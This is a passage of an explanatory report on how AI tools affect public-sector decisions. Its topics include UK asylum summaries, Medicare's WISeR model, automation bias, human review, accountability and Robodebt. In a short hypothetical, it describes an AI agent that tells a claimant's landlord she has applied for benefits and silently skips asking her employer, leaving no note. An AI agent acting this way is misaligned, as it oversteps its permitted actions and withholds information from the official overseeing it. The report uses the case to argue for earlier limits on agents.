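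More recent official claims still measure savings in hours. Computer Weekly's *Lammy announces AI legal assistants for Crown Courts at London Tech Week* quotes David Lammy, the justice secretary, as saying that a transcription tool saved probation staff 25,000 hours over more than 150,000 meetings, or about ten minutes a meeting. One probation officer reported finally having time to look at the person in the room, an improvement in quality that hours saved do not measure.

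In *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms*, the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, expects its new centre for police AI to free 6 million hours a year by 2028, which it equates to 3,000 extra officers. The conversion assumes that an officer works 2,000 hours a year and that minutes saved by many thousands of people can be combined into full-time work. Whether they can depends on how forces rearrange shifts and duties.

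### The asylum pilots

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) comes closer to real casework because it compared officials who had two AI tools with officials who did not. Both tools assist a trained caseworker, who decides each claim.

| | Case summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| What the tool does | Summarises the asylum interview transcript | Finds and summarises policy on the claimant's country |
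| Officials with and without it | 60 and 15, then 45 and 15 | 50 and 30 |
| Cases logged with and without it | 334 and 95 | 270 and 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Accuracy | Specialists removed 9% of summaries | Users found 82% of answers sufficient |

The 23 minutes saved amount to 32% of the time spent reviewing a transcript, which implies that a review takes about 72 minutes without AI. Officials logged their own times, and the Home Office picked the offices because they were available. Even so, these figures are better evidence than the Copilot survey because they come from a comparison of two groups doing the same work.

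The evaluators also reviewed a sample of decisions and found that a similar proportion were sound in each group, which suggests that neither tool made decisions better or worse. For the summaries, this result applies only to screened ones, because specialists had checked every summary before an official saw it and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. The 23 minutes cover only the time decision-makers took to review transcripts, not the time specialists spent checking summaries.

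It is also unclear where the saving comes from. According to a Home Office reply in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, a page of parliamentary answers, decision-makers must read all the evidence and case notes before they decide. If they do, a summary can help them get their bearings or return to a case after a break, which is how users in the pilot described it. But some of the 23 minutes may have come from reading less of the transcript, which would weaken the safeguard that a full reading provides. Interviewees denied that the summaries influenced their decisions, though people are not always good judges of what influences them.

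The Home Office did not claim that the tools saved money. It said that before it could do so, it would need a larger sample, the costs of full deployment and a better understanding of the changes required across the asylum system.

### The asylum tools after the pilots

The policy search tool was available to all asylum decision-makers from July 2025 and the summary tool followed in April 2026, according to the Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*. The group campaigns against AI in immigration decisions and wants the Home Office to suspend both tools. It based its briefing on ministers' letters, parliamentary answers and replies to freedom-of-information requests.

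Home Office specialists sampled 203 summaries between April and July 2026, and 22% failed an initial assessment. At a second stage they examined 56 and failed 30, or 15% of the whole sample. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* compares these rates with the pilot's 9%, but reports that the test for a "fail" is unclear. The specialists may have been stricter this time. Even if the error rate stayed the same, errors would have mattered more after the rollout, because in the pilot somebody removed the bad summaries first.

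The Open Rights Group calculates that the specialists checked only 0.3% of summaries, based on an estimated 70,000 cases in those months. That estimate looks high, since only 64,426 people were waiting for an initial decision at the end of 2025, according to the European Council on Refugees and Exiles' *AIDA Country Report on the United Kingdom*. But a sample of 203 would be a small share of any plausible total. A minister confirmed in August that the Home Office had stopped testing the policy search altogether.

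The office did not close more cases either. The Electronic Immigration Network reports the campaign group's finding that average monthly initial decisions since April 2026 were about 42% lower than a year earlier, while the time from interview to decision had risen by 29%. These figures do not show that the AI slowed the work down. The minister Alex Norris told parliament on 20 April that the summary tool was not yet in operational use (Norris 2026, *Asylum*), so the period includes weeks without it. The queue had also shrunk by almost half during 2025, which left fewer cases to decide. Given these figures, though, the 23 minutes saved in the pilot cannot be read as a forecast of faster decisions, because each official may well save that time while the system as a whole gets slower for other reasons.

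In response, the Home Office told WIRED that the tools "do not make decisions on claims", according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). It said it regularly monitors their performance and has committed to publishing updated evaluations. The borders inspector, who had earlier found that one tool's effectiveness and reliability "varied", is considering whether to investigate.

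### Why savings should grow with the system's role

An assistant can save only part of the time an official spends on a case, because the official still has to read and decide. The saving should grow as the system takes over those steps too. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an official at the housing office spends 60 minutes on a claim, 20 of them writing the letter. Suppose also that one tenant in twenty objects and each objection takes four hours of staff time, which adds an average of 12 minutes to every claim.

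| The system's role | Staff time on the claim | Objections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 minutes | 12 | 72 |
| Drafts the letter in 5 minutes | 45 | 12 | 57 |
| Recommends, and the official checks for 15 minutes | 15 | 12 | 27 |
| Decides and carries out, but passes one claim in ten to an official | 6 | 12 | 18 |

The largest saving in this example comes when the system goes from drafting to recommending, and it depends on officials spending 15 minutes checking instead of 40 minutes reading and thinking. Full automation removes most of the remaining time, but this gain is easily lost. If automatic refusals lead one tenant in ten to object instead of one in twenty, objections take 24 minutes per claim and the total rises to 30 minutes, more than if the system only recommended. The calculation leaves out the cost of the software and the tenants' time.

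The UK evaluations cannot test this reasoning, because every tool in them was an assistant. In the Netherlands, the tax system's computers decided nearly 10 million returns in a year. If each return had taken an official five minutes, the work would have needed more than 800,000 hours. The five minutes is an assumption, and this calculation is no substitute for measuring costs before and after automation, including the costs of corrections and objections. The Dutch system also applies fixed rules to standard data. An agent that reads payslips and employers' letters would need more supervision and would save less per case.

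### Who receives the saving

An office that buys an AI system counts only its own staff time, so its figures leave out any work that passes to other people. For example, a cleaner whose application is automatically refused may have to get a letter from her employer and spend an afternoon at an advice centre. A volunteer there reads her payslips, which the official had not read, and a tribunal reads them too if she appeals.

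UK asylum figures show work moving in this way, though AI was not the cause. The Home Office cut the number of people awaiting an initial decision from 124,802 to 64,426 during 2025. ECRE reports that pending appeals rose from 41,987 to 80,333 over the same year. The two totals are not directly comparable because one counts people and the other counts appeals, but a large part of the queue had clearly moved to the tribunals.

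Many of the refusals were also weak. Judges allowed 39.5% of the 14,117 appeals they decided in 2025, although most appellants could not find a legal aid lawyer. Withdrawals accounted for 31% of all appeals that ended that year, the vast majority because the Home Office withdrew its refusal. The National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, reported that 42% of sampled decisions in the year to May 2025 had significant errors or failed outright.

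The Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration's *An inspection of asylum casework* examined how the Home Office managed quality in the second half of 2025. According to Electronic Immigration Network's *Five reports by independent immigration inspector published*, the inspector found that decision-making had declined to an "unacceptable level" as the backlog was cleared. The errors included both wrong grants and wrong refusals. In *The UK Home Office Asylum Machine Is Moving Faster*, an opinion blog that relays the inspector's figures, therandomarchivist describes an internal sample of 47 decisions to grant asylum, 37 of which lacked sufficient evidence to support them. Appeal figures may capture wrong refusals but would miss wrong grants entirely, because people who receive asylum have no reason to appeal.

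The policy search tool was introduced halfway through 2025 and the summaries only in 2026, so neither can have caused the doubling of the appeals queue during 2024. The case is relevant to AI because it shows that appeals can build up when a department pushes for faster first decisions and quality does not keep up. AI summaries could add to the problem if they contain errors that claimants cannot correct. The Open Rights Group says that claimants do not learn when AI has summarised their case, so a lawyer may first notice the mistake at the appeal.

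Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals* reports that immigration judges, facing a backlog of 104,400 asylum appeals, may use a restricted version of Copilot to prepare hearings and write decisions. The courts service says the AI does not analyse or weigh evidence. If Copilot saves a judge an hour on an appeal, the tribunal can count that as a saving, even if a sound first decision would have made the appeal unnecessary.

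### When a contractor shares in the savings

A public body can also pay a company based on how much money the company's reviews save. The United States is testing this in Medicare, the federal health insurance scheme that mainly covers older people, through the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, which began in six states in January 2026 and runs until the end of 2031. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Medicare Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model* (2025) calls it one of the largest expansions of prior authorisation, meaning approval before treatment, in the history of traditional Medicare. Private companies use AI and other software to review requests for selected services. Under the model's design, a licensed clinician must make any decision to refuse a request, so formally the AI is an assistant.

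A doctor or supplier who does not ask for approval in advance faces a review before Medicare pays the claim. If the company finds that the service does not meet Medicare's criteria, Medicare refuses the claim and the company may receive a payment. To calculate that payment, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the model, starts with the amount Medicare would have paid, then applies a discount, a payment rate and an adjustment for the company's accuracy and timeliness.

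These terms reward refusals, because approving a claim saves no money. Suppose, for illustration, that the formula gives the company 10% of the value of a doubtful $2,000 claim if it refuses it. Refusing then earns the company $200. Suppose also that a wrong refusal costs it $500 in lower quality adjustments, but only if someone detects the error. If one wrong refusal in ten is detected, the expected penalty is $50 and refusing still pays. It stops paying once the detection rate exceeds 40%. The accuracy adjustment therefore works only as well as the checks behind it, which may miss errors when doctors and patients find it too much trouble to object.

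The rule also affects the clinician, who has the formal power to approve the claim but works for a company that earns more when clinicians refuse. An AI system could also become more likely to recommend refusal if the company chose or adjusted it based on how much spending it averted. Salaried officials don't face this pressure because they are paid the same whether they grant or refuse a claim. The pressure does not show that WISeR companies have refused valid claims.

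CMS has tried to limit the pressure. In its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency commits to timeliness, accuracy and transparency and says it will take corrective action where needed. According to the version history in the May 2026 edition of its *WISeR Participant Guide*, CMS changed the payment method in December 2025, shortly before the launch, and in February 2026 clarified the time limits for decisions and a programme of exemptions.

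In *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model*, KFF, a US health policy research organisation, expects a modest effect on spending in the first year because relatively few patients use the services. Skin substitutes, which clinicians use to cover wounds, account for the vast majority of the spending and of its growth, which is largely due to rising prices. Some of this spending may be waste. But averted spending rises by the same amount whether a company stops a useless treatment or refuses a necessary one, so CMS can only tell which it has paid for by checking individual decisions.

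## How does a recommendation become the decision?

Formally, people decide WISeR refusals and British asylum claims, and AI only assists them. But an official can keep formal authority over a case while a system settles its outcome, as happened in the Dutch student grant office. This change can happen without anyone ordering it, through several small choices about screens, staffing and targets that are each reasonable on their own.

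One cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong, which psychologists have studied for decades. It leads to errors of omission, when an official misses a problem because the system raised no alert, and errors of commission, when he follows wrong advice despite contrary evidence in the file. Working conditions are another cause, since even an official with excellent judgement would approve nearly everything if he had three minutes per case and had to explain each disagreement.

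### How an official's choice narrows

Take the cleaner whose average income of 1,600 includes 600 in back pay, and suppose the housing office introduces its AI system in stages. A named official signs every letter at each stage.

At first the system only summarises files, and its summary omits the employer's note about the back pay. Summaries and scores can also change what people consider important. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) cites experiments in which risk scores led judges, law students and lay people to give risk more weight in simulated bail and sentencing decisions, and says people do this without realising it.

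The office then adds a default answer. The screen now shows "refuse: income above limit" with a finished letter underneath. Sending it takes one click, while granting the claim means redoing the calculation and writing a new letter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, or when they viewed AI favourably. Housing officials might take more care than the participants because claimants' rent depends on their decisions, but their screen also makes a wrong suggestion harder to correct than to accept.

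The recommendation also depends on the choice of score threshold, which the official may not see. Suppose the system scores each claim from 0 to 100 for the likelihood that it is invalid, and recommends refusal above 70. It recommends granting a claim that scores 65. If a manager lowers the threshold to 60 after a bad audit, the system recommends refusing the same claim, although nothing in the file has changed. An official who sees the recommendation without the score cannot tell that the case was borderline.

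Letters now go out faster, so the manager raises the daily quota. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites earlier findings that time pressure and complex tasks may make people rely more on decision aids.

The office also requires a written reason and a supervisor's approval for every departure from the recommendation. If it takes an official 3 minutes to agree but 45 to read the payslips and justify a different answer, each disagreement uses up the time for 14 other cases. Allegheny County has such a rule for its child welfare tool. The rule is meant to prevent careless overrides, which also harm people. Green lists it among the mechanisms that researchers should test. An office could reduce the imbalance by also asking for reasons in a random sample of agreements.

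After a few years of using eligibility software, some officials may never have worked out a three-month average from payslips themselves. Shorey (2025), in *AI and Government Workers*, warns that such software and summarising tools can erode an agency's institutional knowledge. Vigilance may also fade. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, draws on his own experiments, in which people came to rely more over time on tools that gave direct answers and were worse at spotting even obvious errors when the tools later went wrong. His article is an opinion piece and gives no figures for the size of the effect. Dependence does not always grow, however. In a 14-week pilot with caseworkers in Los Angeles, described in *Helping the Helpers*, chatbot use tended to decline.

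Adoption targets add pressure from above. If a ministry judges managers on how many cases they handle with AI, much as the UAE will assess its ministers on adoption, an official who keeps checking the payslips looks like a problem to his manager even when he is right.

Finally, another team uses the score for a new purpose. Suppose that 30% of the claims scoring above 70 are invalid. Officials then have good reason to read those claims first. But if the fraud team uses the same score to suspend payments, it stops the rent money of seven people with valid claims for every three with invalid ones. Any test that justified the score's original use is still accurate, but nobody has tested whether the score is good enough for suspending payments.

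The system still counts as an assistant because it only recommends, and no letter goes out unless an official sends it. To find out who effectively decides, the office would need to know how often officials change the result and whether they are right when they do. A low override rate could mean that the recommendations are excellent or that officials aren't checking them. The office could find out which by inserting cases with recommendations it knows to be wrong and counting how many the officials catch.

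### The arithmetic of review

An official who works seven hours a day and needs an hour per claim decides seven claims a day. If he instead approves 140 recommendations a day, he has three minutes for each.

Three minutes may be enough to check a claim that depends on one figure in a reliable register, but not to open three payslips, notice that one is unusually high and telephone an employer. If the official rechecks every case in full, however, he is back to 7 a day, and the office has paid for software that saves no time. Most offices would compromise, for example by reading some claims in full and looking quickly at the rest.

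| Share of claims read in full | Average time per claim | Claims per day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 minutes | 140 |
| 10% | 8.7 minutes | 48 |
| 25% | 17.3 minutes | 24 |
| 50% | 31.5 minutes | 13 |
| All | 60 minutes | 7 |

If the official reads one claim in ten properly, he loses about two-thirds of the extra speed, but he still handles almost seven times as many claims as he did without the system. The office can therefore combine careful review with a large time saving, provided it accepts less than the maximum.

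How much protection this gives depends on which claims he reads. Suppose the system is wrong in 10 out of 100 claims. If the official reads 10 claims at random, he will on average find one of the 10 errors. If a method for picking out doubtful claims puts half of the errors among the 10 he reads, he can correct five. The rule for choosing claims therefore matters as much as the official's skill. If the system itself chooses them, it will overlook the same things it overlooked when assessing the claims. For example, software that has no field for exceptional payments will not mark the cleaner's claim as doubtful.

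### Nevada's five-minute rulings

The news site Gizmodo reported in September 2024 that Nevada's employment department planned to use a Google AI system in appeals over unemployment benefits. The system would read the hearing transcript and the evidence, recommend whether to approve, refuse or modify the claim, and draft the ruling. A human referee would review each draft. Officials expected that writing a ruling would take five minutes in some cases instead of several hours, which would help them clear a backlog left by the pandemic.

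A referee who spent five minutes on each ruling could sign 84 in a day. Five minutes is enough to read a short draft but not the transcript behind it. Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services, which represents claimants, told Gizmodo that the state would save the time it wanted only if the review was cursory. Her objection is strongest where the referee knows the case only through the draft. A referee who conducted the hearing has heard the witnesses and would probably notice if the draft attributed statements to them that they hadn't made.

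Under the plan, a referee who accepted the recommendation would sign it and issue the decision, while one who rejected it would revise the document and the department would then investigate the discrepancy. These investigations could reveal faults in the software, but a referee with a heavy caseload might prefer to avoid them. Lawyers told Gizmodo that a court hearing a further appeal could not substitute its own view of the facts for the referee's, so a missed error could be hard to undo. All this concerns the review as designed before launch, so it does not show how Nevada's referees behaved afterwards.

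### The Veterans Affairs contract list

In early 2025 the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and benefits for veterans, was looking for contracts to cancel. Sahil Lavingia, an engineer with the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, wrote a program that used a language model to label contracts "munchable", meaning fit for cancellation. ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, examined the code and its output and reported in June 2025 that the program had flagged more than 2,000 contracts.

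The program gave the model only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract, roughly 2,500 words. It also valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, according to ProPublica, when some were worth as little as $35,000.

Lavingia told ProPublica that he would never recommend running his code and simply following its output, and the department said that its staff reviewed contracts before cancelling them. ProPublica found that the department had cancelled at least two dozen of the flagged contracts, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research. The department said it had cancelled nearly 600 contracts in total. This does not show that the program caused any particular cancellation, since officials might have picked the same contracts without it.

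Even so, a list like this can shift authority away from reviewers before they start. A reviewer who begins with a flagged contract looks for a reason to keep it, and may never see the contracts that aren't on the list. If the list overstates a contract's value, cancelling it looks more worthwhile. Staff could correct both distortions by reading the contracts, but at an hour each, 2,000 contracts would take one person about a year. Anyone who wanted results in weeks had to trust the list to some degree or employ many more reviewers.

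### What experiments show about deference

In 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published the best-known tests of this behaviour among officials. In three experiments in the Netherlands, they gave participants a prediction of teachers' performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teachers. They told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert.

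The first experiment, with 605 people, and the second, with 904, found no automation bias, meaning participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert. The second also tested selective adherence, which means following advice when it fits a stereotype and discounting it otherwise. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert again made no significant difference.

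The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggested that the childcare benefits scandal, which had recently exposed discrimination by Dutch authorities using an algorithm, had made officials more alert. That is plausible, but the experiment could not test it, and civil servants may instead behave differently from the general public.

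These null results come from comparing AI advice with a human expert's, which limits what they can rule out. An official who follows both equally readily shows no special trust in machines, but the advice may still determine his decision. If a housing office replaced a colleague's occasional opinion with a software recommendation on every file, advice would have more influence even if officials trusted the software no more than the colleague. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also cautioned that automation bias could become more common as officials grow used to AI.

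In a pre-registered survey experiment, 124 street-level police officers similarly tended to trust a mock algorithm's advice when it matched their prior view, rather than defer to it across the board. This points to a different weakness in review. A wrong recommendation to refuse may reassure an official who already suspects a claimant, so the official repeats the error instead of correcting it.

Whether a study finds automation bias seems to depend a good deal on who takes part. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on unfamiliar tasks, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The studies of experts doing tasks from their own jobs found much weaker evidence of bias or none. Online workers earn more by finishing quickly,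 so they may have little reason to check the AI's advice. Officials have professional pride and legal duties, but a high quota could give them a similar incentive to hurry.

In research with language models, the same group of people was misled by wrong advice and failed to use good advice. In *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026), 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles answered 45 multiple-choice questions about food benefits. These caseworkers help people apply, while government staff decide the claims. A control group of 31 worked without suggestions and got 49% right. The other 94 saw a chatbot suggestion beside each question. The researchers set the share of correct suggestions in advance, from 53% to 100%.

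| Accuracy of the chatbot | Accuracy of the caseworkers |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 49% |
| 53–73% | 57% |
| 80–93% | 73% |
| 96–100% | 76% |

Suggestions helped on average, even when many of them were wrong. But a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by two-thirds on the questions that the control group found easiest, which caseworkers would probably have answered correctly by themselves. On the hard questions, caseworkers relied on the suggestions too little. Those who received only correct suggestions scored 65%, although they would have scored 100% by following every one. Gosciak and colleagues call this an "AI underreliance plateau".

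These results suggest that a human check can make decisions less accurate. With the best chatbots, the caseworkers' answers were roughly 20 points less accurate than the chatbots' suggestions. But the researchers had asked the caseworkers not to use search engines or other tools, so they could rely only on memory and judgement. An official with the rulebook and the payslips open might do much better. The questions were also deliberately difficult, and the study measured advice on rules, not the handling of a whole claim.

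In a field experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency, Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, randomly gave analysts case lists drawn up either by their managers or by an algorithm. Separately, they attached suggested completion dates to randomly chosen cases. The algorithm's lists reduced the share of cases completed on time by 5 percentage points, while the suggested dates raised it by about 4.

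In the experiment, a suggestion alone changed when officials finished their work, without taking any power from them. Replacing the managers' discretion made the agency slower, which shows that staff judgement can be useful even when an office sees it as a source of delay. The experiment did not test whether analysts accepted wrong advice, and the effects may differ for other tasks or a better algorithm.

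The order in which officials see information may also matter. *A Human in the Loop Is Not a Human in Charge* describes a simulation in which four language models played officials reviewing welfare claims. The simulated officials made 16,070 decisions in 120 working days, or about 134 a day, close to the 140 in the housing office example. In routine cases, the share of the algorithm's errors they corrected fell by 16.7 to 43.1 percentage points when they saw its recommendation before forming a provisional view. The paper treats this result only as a hypothesis for human experiments.

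Taken together, the experiments suggest that wrong advice causes errors people would otherwise avoid, and that people are poor at telling when to depart from advice. They do not support the broader claim that officials automatically obey machines. Most of the experiments lasted minutes or hours, so they cannot establish how seeing 140 good recommendations a day for two years would affect a clerk.

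### Why Green thinks oversight policies fail

Many governments rely on human review as a safeguard, and some laws require it. Green surveyed 41 policy documents on government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasised that officials must keep their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. He argues that none of these approaches reliably protects the public.

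A ban on solely automated decisions is easy to satisfy, because an agency can add a person who approves everything. People who have discretion over a recommendation often use it badly. Green cites research in which London police judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges frequently overrode risk scores, often to detain defendants whom the tool had recommended for release. Policies that call for meaningful review do not define it, and the usual aids for reviewers have a mixed record. Explanations, for example, can increase people's trust in a recommendation even when it is wrong.

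Green also finds it contradictory that governments adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask those staff to spot its mistakes. Judging whether a prediction is right can be harder than making one. If officials must constantly overrule a system, he argues, the agency should improve it or stop using it instead of counting the overrides as proof of safety.

His second objection is that requiring human review can reassure the public about a bad system and, when the system fails, let its developers and the agency's leaders blame the person who signed. In 2019, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called that person's position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In an automated system, the nearest human operator may absorb the moral and legal blame, which protects the technology and the organisations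 behind it.

Green's example is a Black man in Detroit whom police wrongly arrested after a faulty facial recognition match. The three companies behind the system blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer, yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers may well have been careless, but they had not chosen the system or decided to use it. A housing official who signs the cleaner's refusal after three minutes could likewise be blamed for missing a fact that was not on the screen and that he had no time to find under his quota.

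### When review can work

Defenders of human review also have evidence. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* examined the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, where call screeners were shown some incorrect risk scores. They were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. Green acknowledges this result. The screeners were trained, were doing their real job, and could compare the score with information from the call.

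This suggests that review needs time, independent information and authority. In the housing office, the official needs a quota that leaves him time to open the payslips when something looks odd. He needs the payslips themselves, or a call to the employer, because comparing the system's letter with its own summary only shows whether the two are consistent. He also needs to be able to grant the claim without damaging his record. Personal accountability may help too, since *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites research in which it reduced automation bias. But without time or information, accountability would only make him take more of the blame for errors he could not catch.

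The office could also have officials write down a provisional answer before they see the recommendation. Green considers this promising, and experiments he cites found that it improved people's work with algorithms. But if a provisional answer takes 20 minutes, an official can handle at most 21 claims a day instead of 140. The office might reserve this step for refusals, where a mistake hurts the tenant most, though it would then catch fewer wrong grants.

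Green doubts that training and better design can fully solve the problem, because training reduces automation bias without removing it. He would still let governments use algorithms with human oversight, but he proposes that an agency first justify in writing why a decision needs an algorithm at all, with evidence that the planned form of review works, and then obtain public approval before using the algorithm.

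The disagreement is therefore largely about the burden of proof. Supporters of review can show that it sometimes works, while Green asks each agency to show that its own version does. His demand is reasonable, since an office can test this cheaply. It could give 20 officials a week of normal work that includes 50 wrong recommendations, then compare how many they correct under the usual quota and under a lower one. Catching 45 of the 50 would be good evidence that the officials still decide, while catching only five would show that their signature on the letter is no safeguard.

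### How agents move the point of review

A recommendation gives the official a single thing to check, whereas an agent takes many steps before it produces anything that looks like a decision. If an agent took ten steps per claim and handled 140 claims a day, an official checking every step would have 18 seconds for each. If each step were right 98% of the time and errors were independent, almost one claim in five would contain at least one mistake.

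Checking only the last step is quicker, but some earlier steps cannot be undone. By the time the official sees the proposed refusal of the cleaner's claim, the agent may already have told her landlord that she has applied for benefits. It may also have decided not to ask the employer about the back pay, leaving no note in the file. The official can reject the letter, but he judges the case from a file the agent assembled.

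Review therefore has to start earlier. An office can limit in advance which records an agent may open and whom it may contact, and require approval before any refusal or any message to an outsider. In the opinion article *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, Santoro (2026) calls similar measures guardrails. He argues that agents shift judgement into the choice of objectives, data and permitted trade-offs, so a person who reviews the output deals with effects and not causes. His main example, a city whose management system gradually steers investment towards prosperous districts, is hypothetical, but system designers already made comparable choices in the Dutch student grant and traffic fine systems.

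Early limits are not enough if the agent meets situations that nobody foresaw, so somebody also has to watch it run. Many agencies have no routine for this. *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner, 2025) draws on interviews with six German officials from six agencies. Data protection and security units typically stepped in when a project began, used new data or gained a feature, but oversight was generally not continuous after approval. Because agents generate too many events for separate units to approve one at a time, the paper recommends moving much of the supervision to the departments that use them, with some central control.

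Six interviews in one country cannot establish how common the problem is, and the interviewees raised a difficulty with the proposal. Staff outside the digital units often had heavy workloads and limited digital skills, and saw overseeing imperfect tools as one more burden. An agency that cuts the time allowed per claim because an AI agent does the work has to give some of that time back if it asks the same staff to supervise the agent.

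## Who answers for a decision that software took?

When an agency's own supervision fails to catch a mistake before a letter goes out, the person affected needs somebody outside the agency to find out what happened and make somebody correct it. In 2007 Mark Bovens, who had earlier described how discretion shifted to system designers, divided this process of accountability into stages. An actor, such as a benefits office, explains and justifies its conduct to a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an ombudsman. The forum questions the actor and passes judgement, and the actor may then face consequences. Gualdi and Cordella, in *Artificial Intelligence and Decision-Making*, adopt this definition and argue that AI moves part of the responsibility for a decision from identifiable staff into the structure of an algorithm.

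### What each stage loses

If an official refuses the cleaner's housing benefit because he counted her 600 in back pay as income, he can tell a tribunal why he counted it, and the tribunal can decide whether his reason was good. A letter from an automated system may say only "income above limit". That gives her the result of a rule but not the reason the rule treats back pay as income, which is what she wants to dispute.

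The tribunal also needs someone to question. The official who represents the office can describe the software, but he did not decide the claim. The designer who left exceptional payments off the form has never heard of the cleaner. The minister approved the programme on advice, and the company that built the software followed a specification. Each of them can truthfully say that somebody else made the decision. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson, writing about decisions made by people, called this the problem of many hands. Software involves more people, some of them outside government, and years may pass between their choices and the refusal.

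A decision can be reversed just as effectively whether software or an official made it, but punishment works only on the official. A reprimand or demotion changes behaviour because a person wants to avoid it, and software has no job to lose. If a court orders the agency to pay, taxpayers cover the cost. An official who signed the decision letter may become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for what the software decided, but in a fully automatic system no official signs the letter.

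### Opaque models, secret code and scattered responsibility

People often use "opacity" to describe black-box models, trade secrecy and scattered responsibility, although their causes and remedies differ. A black-box model stays opaque even if the agency publishes its code, so an agency that has to give reasons may need a simpler model. Trade secrecy is a legal barrier. The vendor may know how its product works but have a contract that lets it withhold the details, so the agency can demand access before it buys. Responsibility can remain scattered even when everyone can read the code, because knowing what a formula does doesn't settle who should answer for it. A law or an instruction has to name someone who will.

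The person affected often cannot tell whether the agency is unable to explain a decision, is not allowed to, or has not worked out whose job it is, because the answer is equally unhelpful in each case. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh, in an opinion article against the UAE's programme, describe how Arkansas and Idaho replaced nurses with algorithms in assessing disabled people's home care. Some people lost 20–50% of their care overnight. According to the article, nobody could fully explain the Arkansas system, including its creators.

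Sill (2026), in *Government agencies must be held responsible for negative outcomes*, calls for enforceable accountability for vendors' systems as well as an agency's own. If the agency answers for both, the citizen has one place to seek redress, and the agency can pursue the vendor under their contract. Albania's Constitutional Court ruled similarly on Diella, placing responsibility on the body that holds the legal power.

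*Artificial intelligence to support public sector decision-making* (Gualdi and Cordella, 2024) examines British visa processing and COMPAS, a risk-scoring tool used in American courts. It describes an "entangled accountability" in which people and machines share responsibility. This idea fairly describes how a result comes about, but using it to decide who must answer for that result is risky because nobody answers for the machine's share.

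### How Robodebt turned an annual income into a debt

Robodebt was the popular name for an Australian government scheme to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. The government piloted it in 2015 and ran it for about four years after its online launch in 2016. The scheme used simple fixed rules, not machine learning, and anyone could have done its central calculation by hand. Murray, Cheong and Paterson (2023), in *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt*, point out that its harms were therefore entirely predictable. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (2026), the legal scholar Terry Carney, who criticised the scheme while it was running, calls it "a stretch" to class it as automated decision-making at all, since it mostly removed the people from an existing process.

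A royal commission, a public inquiry with strong powers, reported on the scheme in July 2023. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces the commission's account of what happened.

Australian law based benefits on what a person actually earned in each fortnight. Employers reported earnings to the tax office for longer periods, often a whole year. The Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid the benefits, had compared its own records with the tax office's for years, but it treated a mismatch only as a reason to investigate. Its officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those most likely to involve an overpayment. An officer read the file, contacted the person and, if that did not resolve the mismatch, asked the employer for more exact figures.

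Under Robodebt, the person received an automated instruction to explain the mismatch online. If she did not reply, could not explain it, or agreed with the employer's total, the software spread that total evenly across the fortnights in the period and recalculated her benefit from the average.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then is unemployed and claims benefit for the next 13. Averaging spreads her A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights, so she appears to have earned A$1,000 in each. Suppose also, with invented benefit rules, that the full payment is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100.

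| | Each fortnight with work | Each fortnight without work |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | None claimed | A$500 |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | A$0 | A$500 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | None claimed | A$50 |
| False debt | A$0 | A$450 |

She owes nothing, but over 13 fortnights the false debt comes to A$5,850, and the scheme's 10% penalty would raise it to A$6,435. Averaging would have been accurate if she had earned the same amount every fortnight, but people who need benefits for part of a year are especially likely to have uneven incomes.

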